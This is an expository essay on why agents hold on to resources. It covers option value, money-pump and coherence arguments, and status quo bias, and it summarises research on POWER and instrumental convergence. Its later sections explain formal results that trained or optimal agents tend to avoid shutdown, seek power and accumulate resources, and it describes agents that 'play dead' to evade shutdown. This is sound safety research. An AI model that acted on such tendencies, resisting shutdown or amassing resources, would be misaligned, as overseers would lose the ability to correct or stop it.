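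The mug experiment gives a much lower estimate of option value's share of the gap. The median seller's price was $4.25 higher than the median buyer's, and $4.00 of that difference was between sellers and choosers, who faced the same choice between a mug and money. Option value could explain that $4.00 only if owning a mug changed what people believed about trading one later. People do respond to what they would lose by waiting or by reversing a decision, but the evidence suggests that something other than option value causes most of the gap for ordinary goods.

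## Whether keeping is consistent choice, attachment or error

An agent that demands more to sell a resource than it would pay to buy it may be hedging, attached to what it owns, unable to compare its options, or wrong. The usual test for whether its preferences contradict each other is whether a trader who knew them could make a guaranteed profit at the agent's expense.

### Buying low and selling high

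A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The academic starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap to C, $20 to swap to B, and $20 to swap back to A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

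Such a loss shows a fault in the preferences only if the agent knew in advance which offers were coming. An academic who looked ahead would take C and refuse the next swap. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for a small payment to go away. If the academic doesn't pay, the dean will offer B and, if that is refused, C. The academic knows they would accept C if they refused B, and they prefer B to C, so they would take B. But they would rather pay a little to keep A than end up with B, so even with foresight they pay for a contract that was free.

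A trader cannot profit by repeatedly selling an allocation to the computing agent from the earlier example and buying it back. The agent buys at 35 credits or less and sells at 55 or more, so the trader would lose at least 20 credits each time. If the agent instead bought at 55 and sold at 35, the trader would gain 20 credits each time.

The general proof comes from the theory of desirable gambles, which *Nonlinear desirability theory* (Miranda and Zaffalon, 2022) extends. The theory describes an agent by the set of gambles it would accept. In the standard version, an agent that accepts each of two gambles also accepts their sum, and a consistent agent never accepts a sum that loses whatever happens. Let G be what the allocation turns out to be worth. Buying at 55 is the gamble G − 55, and selling at 35 is the gamble 35 − G. They add up to −20 for every G, so a consistent agent cannot accept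 both. Buying at 35 and selling at 55 add up to +20, so this argument does not rule out accepting both.

The proof assumes that both prices hold at the same time and that nobody can undo a trade. In an earlier example, an agent that could cheaply reverse its trades would pay up to 8 for a good it would sell for as little as 2, which breaks the usual order. The agent is still safe from the money pump because it learns what the good is worth after the purchase, and it would return a worthless one for a refund rather than sell it for 2.

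A hedging agent can lose money. Dixit's firm pays 4 each time it enters a market, and if the price then falls far enough, it leaves with nothing to sell. But nobody knows in advance that the price will fall, and the firm expects each entry to be profitable. Gustafsson rules out exploiters who know more than the agent, because an agent can lose to a better-informed trader without being irrational.

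### One ranking and two starting points

The computing agent still seems to contradict itself, because it would rather keep an allocation than swap it for 50 credits, but would also rather keep 50 credits than swap them for an allocation. The contradiction disappears once the description of each position includes how the agent got there and what it would lose by changing its mind.

| Position at the end of today | Expected worth in credits |
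|---|---|
| 50 credits, and the agent never had an allocation | 75 |
| An allocation that the agent already had | 70 |
| 50 credits from selling an allocation | 65 |
| An allocation that the agent bought for 50 credits | 60 |

The agent ranks these four positions in the same order wherever it starts. If it starts with an allocation, it can reach only the two middle positions and chooses to keep. If it starts with 50 credits, it can reach only the top and bottom positions and chooses to wait. The two positions with credits differ in value by 10, the expected cost of trading back, and so do the two with an allocation.

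This is ordinary expected-utility maximisation, in which an agent assigns a number to each final outcome and picks the option with the highest average. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes such an agent as ranking each option by the best it can expect from later decisions, regardless of its own past choices. The past affects the agent's choice only by determining which fees lie ahead.

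Splitting outcomes in this way could make any choices look consistent. The academic might say that having contract A after paying the dean is different from simply having contract A. Gustafsson's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if an agent could rationally care about the difference. The computing agent meets this condition because it cares about credits and the fee is in credits. Without the fee, both positions with credits would be worth 75 and both with an allocation would be worth 70. A hedging agent would then sell, and if an agent still refused, its refusal would need another explanation.

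### Four reasons for keeping the same thing

Attachment could also explain keeping. In theories of reference-dependent preferences, a person has a separate ranking of outcomes for each reference point, which is usually what the person owns. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, point out that the best-known version, by Tversky and Kahneman, allows cycles. Someone who owns x might swap it for y, then y for z, then z for x, and a trader could charge for every swap. Munro and Sugden propose a version that rules out these cycles but still explains the gap between buying and selling prices, so attachment need not be inconsistent either.

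Keeping what one owns may involve a failure of foresight. Munro and Sugden note that owners in Knetsch's experiment with mugs and chocolate formed a preference for whichever item they had been given within minutes, so the preference would arguably have reversed soon after a swap. They cite some evidence that people don't predict this change. A shop could exploit this failure by lending out a mug for free and asking for payment later. An agent that keeps things only as a hedge would pay more after the trial only if it had learned something good about the mug.

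Attachment and uncertainty can also work together. Loomes, Orr and Sugden's model in *Taste uncertainty and status quo effects in consumer choice* assumes that people don't know how much they will enjoy a good and mind losses of enjoyment more than they welcome gains. They therefore prefer what they already have, though their preferences don't form cycles. This preference for the status quo varies between situations and may fade. Zhao and Kling say their model could include attachment if owners had a higher estimate of the good's average value.

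The agent may also be unable to rank its options. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, drops the assumption of completeness, under which an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. He adds an assumption of inertia, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. In Bewley (2011), *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, such an agent has a set of probability estimates and makes a change only if the change raises its expected payoff under every one of them.

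Suppose a good is worth 10 or 0, and the agent knows only that the chance of 10 is somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent. The good's average value is between 3 and 7, so the agent will buy only below 3 and sell only above 7, even if it expects to learn nothing and has no later chance to trade. The gap between these prices comes from doubt about the odds. If the agent became sure that the chance was exactly 50 per cent, both prices would be 5, although the good could still turn out to be worth 10 or 0.

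Inertia also keeps an agent with incomplete preferences from making a series of choices that don't fit together. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000) explains that Bewley introduced it for this purpose. Suppose the computing agent cannot compare its allocation with a block of storage. It might swap the allocation for the storage, then pay 1 credit to swap the storage for an allocation like the first. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but the agent ends up with what it started with, less 1 credit. An agent that leaves the status quo only for something it prefers would not make the first swap.

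The remaining possibility is error. An agent may keep a resource because it paid a lot for it, although the money is gone either way, or because it never gets round to reviewing what it has. *Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) looked at an American pension scheme with some 850,000 members. Each year, members could change how they divided future contributions between a fund of shares and a fund of bonds, loans and property, at no cost. Only 28 per cent of those who answered a survey had ever done so, or fewer than 2.5 per cent a year. Since changing back was also free, the cost of reversal can't explain their reluctance.

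Members who kept their original plan might still have been happy with it. To separate habit from preference, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared old and new members of health plans at Harvard University, using the new members as a control group because they had no existing plan to keep. Among employees aged 21 to 31, 27.4 per cent of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 6.4 per cent of new members. The gap was similar in older age groups. Health plans provide weaker evidence against an option-value explanation than pensions do, because changing health plans can mean losing a doctor.

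The table sets out what each explanation predicts for an agent that is refusing to sell.

| Reason for keeping | The agent learns what the resource is worth | It can cheaply get the resource back | The carrying cost rises | It can learn nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Sells at any price above that worth | Sells for less | Sells once waiting costs more than it gains | Sells at the average value |
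| Attachment | Still asks for more than that worth | May ask for less, if the loss feels smaller | Sells once the cost outweighs the felt loss | No change |
| Incomplete preferences with inertia | Sells like a hedging agent, unless its doubts are about values | Sells for less if it will learn something first | Sells once selling is better on every estimate | No change |
| Sunk-cost mistake | Keeps it if it paid a lot | No change | May go on paying to justify the first payment | No change |
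| Random error or neglect | No reliable change | No reliable change | Sells only if it notices | No reliable change |

The last column best separates hedging from the rest, because an agent that still asks a price well above the average value when it can learn nothing more is not hedging.

A guarantee of cheap re-acquisition is less decisive. Suppose the agent with estimates between 30 and 70 per cent has its last chance to sell today. A buyer offers 5 for the good and promises to sell it back for 6 after the agent has learned its value. Selling loses 1 if the good is worth 10 and gains 5 if it is worth nothing. The agent expects to gain on every estimate, so it sells. Inertia could therefore also explain why the buy-back guarantee at the sports-card show lowered asking prices.

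Unlike doubts about facts, doubts about values can cause inertia that more information would not end. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, describes people who are of several minds about a trade-off because the goods do not provide different amounts of a single benefit. Someone torn between a job near family and a better job abroad may know everything about both and still be unable to rank them.

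Windfalls provide another test. An agent making the sunk-cost mistake keeps things because of what it paid for them, so it should readily give up what it got for free. Under the other explanations, an agent should hold on to windfalls, though a neglectful one would do so only because it never reviews what it has.

### Keeping after reflection

If someone showed the computing agent every step of its reasoning, it would still keep the allocation, because its choice does not depend on a mistake. By contrast, an agent that keeps something because of past spending has no reason to keep it once it accepts that the money is gone.

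Attachment is harder to classify as consistent choice or error. Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. He says that theories that judge rationality by the agent's own attitudes cannot plausibly condemn it, and that a theory that goes beyond those attitudes might hold that existing things of value deserve some loyalty. Someone who agreed would still keep an old mug after reflection, though someone who learned that the preference would vanish minutes after a swap might not.

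Economists disagree about how to model people who keep what they have, and the choice of model affects whether anyone can predict a change in their behaviour. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects to treating one person with different possessions as several people with different preferences, because this makes it impossible to say whether a trade made the person better off and hard to predict when the person will adopt a new rule. He instead proposes a single set of preferences that never changes but is incomplete.

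A hedging agent can follow a stable policy while its holdings change. Once it knows that the second job isn't coming, it sells the allocation. It goes on holding only if new uncertainty keeps arising. Suppose the chance of a job is the same every week until one comes. Ignoring interest, an agent that sells pays the 20-credit fee when the job comes, while an agent that keeps the allocation pays 5 credits a week until then. If the weekly chance is one in two, the wait averages two weeks and holding costs 10 credits on average, so the agent keeps the allocation. If the chance is one in ten, holding costs 50 credits on average, so the agent sells. Keeping and selling cost the same on average when the chance is one in four.

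General-purpose resources fit this pattern best, because a new possible use can appear as soon as an old one falls through. A specialised part for a cancelled project has no such series of possible uses, so a hedging agent would give it up.

### Imagined uses, wrong estimates and old habits

Critics of this account can object that an agent can always imagine another use for a resource. The objection is serious when storage is cheap. If holding the allocation cost 0.1 credits a week instead of 5, the agent should keep it for any job with more than a one in two hundred chance of coming up each week, and almost any job might seem that likely.

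But imagining uses for a resource implies predictions that the agent can check. Suppose it thinks of a hundred separate uses and gives each a 1 per cent chance of arising in any week. It should then expect about one use a week, and the chance of ten weeks without any would be roughly one in 23,000. If it kept the same estimates after ten such weeks, it would no longer be learning, and its reluctance to sell would belong in the bottom row of the table. Option value justifies keeping the resource only if the agent can say what news would make it sell and by when it expects to hear.

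Agents can also miscalculate, and these errors don't cancel out, because experience corrects a belief that makes an agent too ready to sell but not one that makes it too reluctant. Suppose the computing agent believes that the fee for trading back is 20 credits when it is really 8. Selling is then worth 71 credits, and the agent loses 1 credit by keeping the allocation. Because it never sells, it never pays the fee or discovers its mistake. If it instead believes that the fee is 8 when it is really 20, it sells and loses 5 credits on average, but half the time it has to pay the fee and learns the real amount.

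An agent may also inherit a "just in case" habit from a time when replacements were scarce. People who lived through shortages may save string, and a software agent could carry over a rule from a system in which processor time was hard to get. Following a rule without reconsidering it every day is not in itself irrational. *Rational Status Quo* (Gilboa and Wang, 2018) models a decision-maker that considers several theories, one of which is that its current choice is best. It keeps that choice as long as this theory fits the cases it has seen better than any rival does. The paper works out which patterns of staying and changing are compatible with this model.

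A habit of keeping things could pass that test if the person would drop it after seeing enough evidence that replacements are cheap. It is doubtful that the pension savers pass. During the 1980s the returns on the two funds varied widely, both individually and relative to each other, yet members barely changed how they divided their contributions. Each member may have had a theory that survived the evidence, but neglect is the simpler explanation.

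### What coherence arguments establish

Writers on AI safety have often argued that capable AI systems will end up as expected-utility maximisers, because any other agent would pursue strategies that are worse for it in some way and better in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem shows this. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The theorem does not address exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns inferior strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

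Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, and completeness is the difficult case. The pair of swaps between allocation and storage shows that an agent with incomplete preferences *might* lose a credit, but nothing forces it to. Gustafsson accepts this and constructs a stronger case. In terms of the computing example, suppose the agent has an allocation and knows that it will get up to four offers, and that accepting one ends the series:

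1. keep the allocation and pay 1 credit,
2. keep the allocation and pay 2 credits,
3. swap it for the storage,
4. swap it for the storage and pay 1 credit.

At the last offer, the agent could choose either option. To avoid the risk of paying for storage that it could have had for free, it should accept the third offer. At the second offer, it could therefore choose either the allocation less 2 credits or the storage. To avoid the risk of paying 2 credits, it should accept the first offer and pay 1 credit, even though it could have kept the allocation for free by refusing all four offers.

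Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that follows it is safe from every money pump for completeness. If the agent also has transitive preferences and foresight, it never has to act against a preference. Bewley's inertia works here too, because an agent that is sure to keep the status quo at the last offer has no risk to avoid at the earlier ones. Gustafsson rejects such replies because he holds that only the options still open should guide a choice, and that an option the agent gave up earlier is a sunk cost.

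The dispute is therefore about whether a rational agent may let its past choices guide it. The computing agent does not need to settle this, because its preferences are complete and it looks only at future fees and prices. An agent with incomplete preferences does need something like Thornley's policy or Bewley's rule, and critics doubt that this leaves its preferences unchanged. One commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, which states the idea formally, objects that the policy only moves the narrowing of incomplete preferences to the very beginning. A critic of *There are no coherence theorems* finds completeness reasonable and asks for a concrete example of a capable, economically useful system without it. By contrast, Bales, Cohen and Handfield say in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life and that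 decision theory should change to cover them.

Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own work on power-seeking, but he doubts that the threat of sure losses would push every well-optimised system towards maximising expected utility. Even if it did, we could infer little about how readily a system gives things up, because an expected-utility maximiser keeps the allocation when storage costs 5 credits a week and sells it when storage costs 15.

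Pressure from exploiters would not remove the gap between buying and selling prices either, whatever causes it, because no trader can profit from an agent that buys low and sells high. If the gap is a mistake, the agent loses by refusing good offers. An agent that refuses 50 credits for something worth only 40 to it is 10 credits worse off, but nobody has taken those credits, and its accounts will not show the loss.

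## What the theorem on optimal policies and power says about keeping resources

The computing agent has one goal, and it keeps its allocation because trading back would cost a fee and it will soon learn more. The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents with many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of that thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proving that in certain environments, keeping options open is optimal for most of the goals an agent could have. The proof is based on how many goals favor each choice and does not depend on the agent learning anything, so it gives a different reason for holding on to resources than option value does.

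### A measure of power

A Markov decision process models an agent that moves between states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the odds of each next state. Every state has a reward, and a reward next period counts β times as much as the same reward today. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. The odds do not depend on how the agent reached its current state, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. For the computing agent, 50 credits from a sale and 50 credits it always had would be different states.

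Let R(s) be the reward in state s, and let V*(s) be the expected total reward from s onwards under an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s) = (1 − β)/β × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

E averages over possible reward functions, each of which gives a number to every state. For each function, V* is the value of acting optimally. The formula subtracts R(s) because an agent already in s cannot affect that reward, and the factor (1 − β)/β converts a total into an average per period. POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over the goals it might have.

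Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so it gets the same reward forever, and the state's POWER is 1/2. In another state, the agent can either stay or move to a neighboring state and stay there. It settles wherever the reward is higher, so the POWER is 2/3. If a very patient agent could visit the neighboring state but had to return immediately, the POWER would be about 0.58.

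### More options for most goals

The paper shows that states with more options have more POWER for most reward functions, and that actions keeping more options open tend to be optimal. An option here is a pattern of visits to later states that the agent could bring about. One state has more options than another if its patterns include a copy of the other's, made by swapping the labels of some pairs of states.

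Turner and colleagues define "most" by considering every way of rearranging a reward function's values among the states. When two actions are compared, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the one that keeps more options open as favour the other, so "most" can mean exactly half. Under further conditions, the majority is strict for at least some reward functions, but ties remain possible for others, such as one that gives every state the same reward.

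*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once or survive and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Dying has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, and one of the fruits has it in the other four. Surviving is therefore best in two-thirds of the orders, and the same is true for any three different utilities.

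The main theorem of Turner and colleagues covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, and under certain symmetries most reward functions lead it to the larger of two sets of lasting outcomes. Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave, while staying active usually gives it access to several states in which it could settle. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. They add that designers do not choose rewards at random, so some rearrangements of a reward function across states are more likely than others.

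Counting is necessary because the two actions lead to different outcomes. If an agent with a resource can still do everything it could do without the resource, on the same terms, having it is at least as good for every reward function. The theorem also covers cases in which an agent gives up some outcomes to gain a larger number of others.

An action that leads to more POWER can still be the worse choice for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three lasting outcomes. Going north-east leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which the agent can reach two of the same outcomes sooner. Yet north-east is optimal two times in three, because the best outcome is usually one of those two. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise point out that greater POWER need not help with every objective.

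### The agent's uncertainty and the observer's

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. Behind the left door it can choose either outcome X or Y, and behind the right door it can have only Z. The utilities of the three outcomes are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The better of X and Y is worth 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 for Z.

If the agent will learn its utilities after going through a door, it should go left, because it can then take the better of X and Y. The extra 1/6 in average reward is a quasi-option value. If the agent will never learn its utilities, it can act only on average reward, which is 1/2 behind either door, so neither waiting nor having two outcomes to choose from is worth anything extra to it.

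If the agent already knows its utilities, there is no option value either. It goes to the best of the three outcomes, which is behind the left door two times in three. The theorem is about agents like this, so the 2/3 is an average that an observer calculates across many possible agents, and it need not match what any one of them expects to get. In real-options theory, the agent itself is uncertain, so it makes the calculation.

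The two kinds of uncertainty also give different predictions. Agents that will learn their utilities later all go left, while a third of those that already know them go right, and more information about their goals would not change their choice. Turner and colleagues note that their results hold even if the observer knows the agent's reward function, because the count covers every rearrangement of that function. But an observer who knows the function can work out what the agent will do without counting.

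An agent that knows its reward function may still be uncertain about events. The computing agent knows that it wants credits but not whether a second job will come. A Markov decision process can represent the job's arrival as a chance event. V* for that one reward function then includes the option value of waiting to find out, without any averaging over other goals.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, connect POWER to option value directly. In their model, an assistant does not know its reward function, but a person will reveal it at some later time. They compare the assistant to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders, or to a driver without a passenger who waits where many passengers are likely to be. They prove that

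expected value = average reward collected before learning + discounted POWER of the state in which the agent learns.

Both terms use the same per-period normalisation. The assistant is a hedging agent, and the average in POWER now describes its own uncertainty. It should seek POWER if all states have the same average reward, and collect as much average reward as it can if all states have the same POWER.

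The balance depends on how soon the assistant expects to learn. If it has the same chance p of learning its reward function in every period, it should act as if the reward in each state were

(1 − p) × average reward + p × average optimal value,

with a discount factor of (1 − p)β. As p falls towards zero, POWER stops mattering and only the average reward is left. An assistant that never expects to learn what it is for has no reason of this kind to keep anything in reserve.

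An equivalent version of the formula compares each state with the one the assistant would have reached by following some default policy, such as doing nothing. It rewards the assistant for moving to a state with a higher average optimal value and penalises it, by the same measure, for moving to one with a lower value. The assistant therefore has a reason to gain options as well as to keep them. Attainable utility preservation, an earlier method for limiting an AI system's side effects, instead penalises an agent for becoming either more or less able to pursue other goals.

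### The same inequality for gaining and keeping

An agent compares the same two states when it decides whether to gain a resource and when it decides whether to keep it: one with the resource and one without. Let G be the value of the first minus the value of the second, as in Dixit's model. If moving between the states costs nothing, an agent acquires the resource, or keeps it if it already has it, when G is positive. The theorem ranks the states, so it favours gaining and keeping equally and gives no reason to expect an agent to be slower to sell than to buy.

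A gap appears when making a change lowers the agent's payoff. If acquiring the resource lowers it by k and giving the resource up lowers it by l, the agent makes no change as long as G is between −l and k. To see how this differs from option value, suppose that an agent with a resource can choose between X and Y, an agent without it gets Z, and each agent can trade only once. The table shows the share of agents that would acquire the resource if they lacked it and the share that would keep it if they had it.

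| What the agent knows about its utilities | Acquires if moving is free | Keeps if moving is free | Acquires if moving costs 0.25 | Keeps if moving costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows them | 67% | 67% | 42% | 86% |
| Will learn them after trading | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Will never learn them | Indifferent | Indifferent | 0% | 100% |

When moving costs 0.25, 44 per cent of the agents that already know their utilities would neither acquire the resource nor give it up. They have nothing left to learn, so they stay put only because of the cost. The cost also reduces the share that would acquire the resource from 67 to 42 per cent, which is no longer a majority. The agents that will learn their utilities later value having the resource at 1/6 more than going without it, so all of them would acquire it at a cost of 0.1, but none would at 0.25.

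Turner and colleagues also prove that if a patient agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the two states have almost equal POWER. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor β of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent in the worse state is only one step from the better one, so it loses no more than about one period's reward. If an agent could always get a processor back immediately and for free, holding one in the meantime would add almost nothing to its POWER.

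The result that keeping options open gives an agent more POWER assumes that the agent cannot return to the point of choice after taking the action that leaves fewer options. The result that keeping options open tends to be optimal assumes that the agent can reach the states that follow either action only by taking that action or an equivalent one. These conditions fit a choice such as shutdown better than the sale of something the agent could buy back.

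The theorem is also harder to apply when resources have prices. Its rewards depend only on states, so paying 50 credits must be represented as a move to a state where the agent has 50 fewer credits. An agent that sells its allocation loses the outcomes that need processor time but gains those that need money. The theorem ranks these two sets of outcomes only if one contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues say that the two results on options require symmetries that are hard to satisfy, although their main theorem applies more widely. Tarsney says that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks an agent's options.

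The theorem most clearly supports keeping a windfall, because the agent gives up nothing to get it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies for very patient agents also tend to accumulate more resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad (2026) says in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that they take this step without extended argument.

### Taking resources in order to use them

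Three years earlier, Benson-Tilsen and Soares had modelled resources explicitly. In their model, resources determine which actions the agent can take. Resources are never harmful, and any the agent does not use in one period remain available in the next, with no carrying cost. The agent knows its own goal and how every action will turn out, so it has nothing to learn by waiting.

The theorems on "cheap lunches", actions that return whatever resources they use, extend to an agent that cares slightly about the place it would take resources from. The agent will still take the resources if it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose by changing that place.

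In the Bit Universe example, each region is a row of positions that can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which permanently turns that position into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it cares about some regions more than others and is indifferent to one of them. If the other regions contain enough 0s at the start, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the positions in the region the agent is indifferent to. If the agent does care about that region, it burns the positions there or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0.

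This agent takes almost everything within reach, but it does not hedge. It values only the final state of the universe, and energy left over at the end is worth nothing to it. It acquires each unit for a use it has already planned, whereas the computing agent keeps its allocation because it does not yet know whether the allocation will be useful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that assuming an agent can maximise expected utility amounts to assuming it is more or less omniscient. Such an agent would have no reason to keep spare resources in case they proved useful.

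### Decision-makers that need not be optimal

Practical AI systems do not follow optimal policies, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure has some setting, such as a reward function, that affects what it chooses. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting always turns a choice from the first set into a choice from the second. If n separate rearrangements do this without producing the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because a player who prefers to die would survive if the utility of dying were swapped with that of either fruit.

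The retargetability condition covers any procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, which can include a hedging agent, but it also covers procedures that give no value to options. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples picks an outcome at random, so it survives two times in three. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing its settings has no effect. A tendency to end up in the larger set is therefore weak evidence that a system is keeping resources because it expects to learn more.

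The count also depends on whether one rearranges the rewards of actions or of outcomes. At the start of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can jump or go up, down, left or right. If a procedure picks the action with the highest reward, at least four times as many rearrangements favour one of the other four actions as favour going down. But if the player would die unless it went down, counting later outcomes would favour going down. Similarly, if an agent can keep an allocation or sell it to any of four buyers, counting actions favours selling by four to one, while counting what the agent could go on to do might favour keeping it. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

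A learning algorithm needs some ability to be retargetable over outcomes. The algorithm DQN, for example, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game, whatever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms. It can get only a key in the first room, but it can also get a sword further on. If the key is worth more, it may stay in the first room, but if the two rewards are swapped, it leaves to get the sword.

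"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and that the agents they produce will therefore tend to seek power. But the theorem does not apply to systems that are not retargetable, and the paper reports no clear way to extend it to settings with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. The paper also cites Turner's argument that training with a reward does not ensure that the resulting agent tries to maximise that reward.

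### Agents that learn a goal in training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask which goals training might produce. They start from the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent that has always found the coin at the end of a level may have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. Both goals fit its training, but they lead to different behaviour if someone moves the coin.

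Suppose the agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training. Its training does not determine the rewards of the new states, so any rearrangement of those rewards is still compatible with that training. If shutting down is optimal under one reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly makes carrying on optimal. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent when n is nine.

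The proof requires the agent to be patient enough for the repeated visits to be worth more than one visit today. Suppose the agent reaches a state after ten steps and stays there forever. Those visits are worth about 3.9 visits today if β is 0.9, but only about 0.004 if β is 0.5. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that no reward is negative.

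The assumption about negative rewards matters because a negative reward works like a carrying cost. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes an agent from earlier work whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the shutdown state, where they are zero. Each period of activity lowers the agent's total reward, so it shuts down as soon as it can.

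### Later results on shutdown and options

Gunter and colleagues then ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. Suppose every policy within some distance of optimal reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that after a small enough change to the environment, policies within half that distance of optimal take fewer than N + 1 steps, provided they do not "play dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but can be left. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state. Playing dead preserves option value because the agent can get back what it gives up. For agents that follow a fixed policy, such as language models, they instead prove a limit on how fast the chance of not shutting down can rise as inputs move away from those used in testing.

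In other recent work, the agent itself is uncertain, as in real options. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that an agent can seek power because of its own drive to reduce uncertainty and keep many actions available. In its example, an agent chooses between a region where it would have many possible actions and partial knowledge, and one where it would have fewer actions and less information. If the immediate reward is the same in both, an agent that cares only about external reward might be indifferent, but an agent with this drive prefers the region with more control because it may discover useful strategies there.

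A hedging agent would also prefer that region if it expected the discoveries to serve its goal. The two agents may behave differently once nothing is left to discover. When the computing agent learns that the second job is not coming, it sells its allocation, whereas an agent with a drive to keep actions available could still have a reason to keep it.

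## How far a preference for more options predicts accumulation

The theorems on POWER assume that an agent collects a reward in every state and adds the rewards up. But instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for almost any goal in almost any situation, so philosophers have asked how much of the result holds under weaker assumptions. A preference for having more options still follows. That preference is a reason to keep a resource when keeping it requires no sacrifice. It is much less often a reason to give something up to acquire a resource, and sometimes it is a reason not to.

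### Power as a larger set of prospects

Tarsney works with decision trees. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others the branch is determined by chance, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, so it fixes a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent can reach a set of lotteries from each point in the tree, and it takes the branch whose set contains the lottery with the highest expected utility.

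The observer does not know the agent's utilities, so Tarsney draws them at random under three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely an assignment is. No range of assignments may have probability zero. The agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities are independent or evenly spread, because he wants to represent only ignorance.

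A ranking of positions in the tree is weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney tests four ways of ranking positions by power.

| One position has more power if its set of lotteries | Name | Convergence |
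|---|---|---|
| contains the other set and more | Inclusion | Strict |
| extends beyond the other set in every direction | Interiority | Absolute |
| contains a relabelled copy of the other set and more | Permuted inclusion | Weak |
| extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | Permuted interiority | Strict |

Suppose an agent can aim at any of three outcomes, A, B and C. It has a 50 per cent chance of getting the outcome it aims at and a 25 per cent chance of getting each of the others. A free licence would raise its chance of success to 60 per cent, but only when it aims at A. This is a case of inclusion, because the agent keeps all its old options and gains a new one. An agent that likes A best gains from the licence, while an agent that likes A least never uses it and is indifferent. If indifferent agents choose at random, more than half of all agents take the licence.

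Extra processor time might instead raise the chance of success to 60 per cent whichever outcome the agent aims at. In this case, called interiority, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others gains, because it can move a little probability from outcomes it likes less to the one it likes best. Money, energy and computing power come closest to the strongest form of convergence because they can help with whatever an agent is trying to do, though Tarsney concedes that saying they help with *any* goal takes quite a bit of idealisation. Survival and free information usually satisfy at least inclusion, since a surviving agent could still do nothing and an informed agent could ignore what it has learned.

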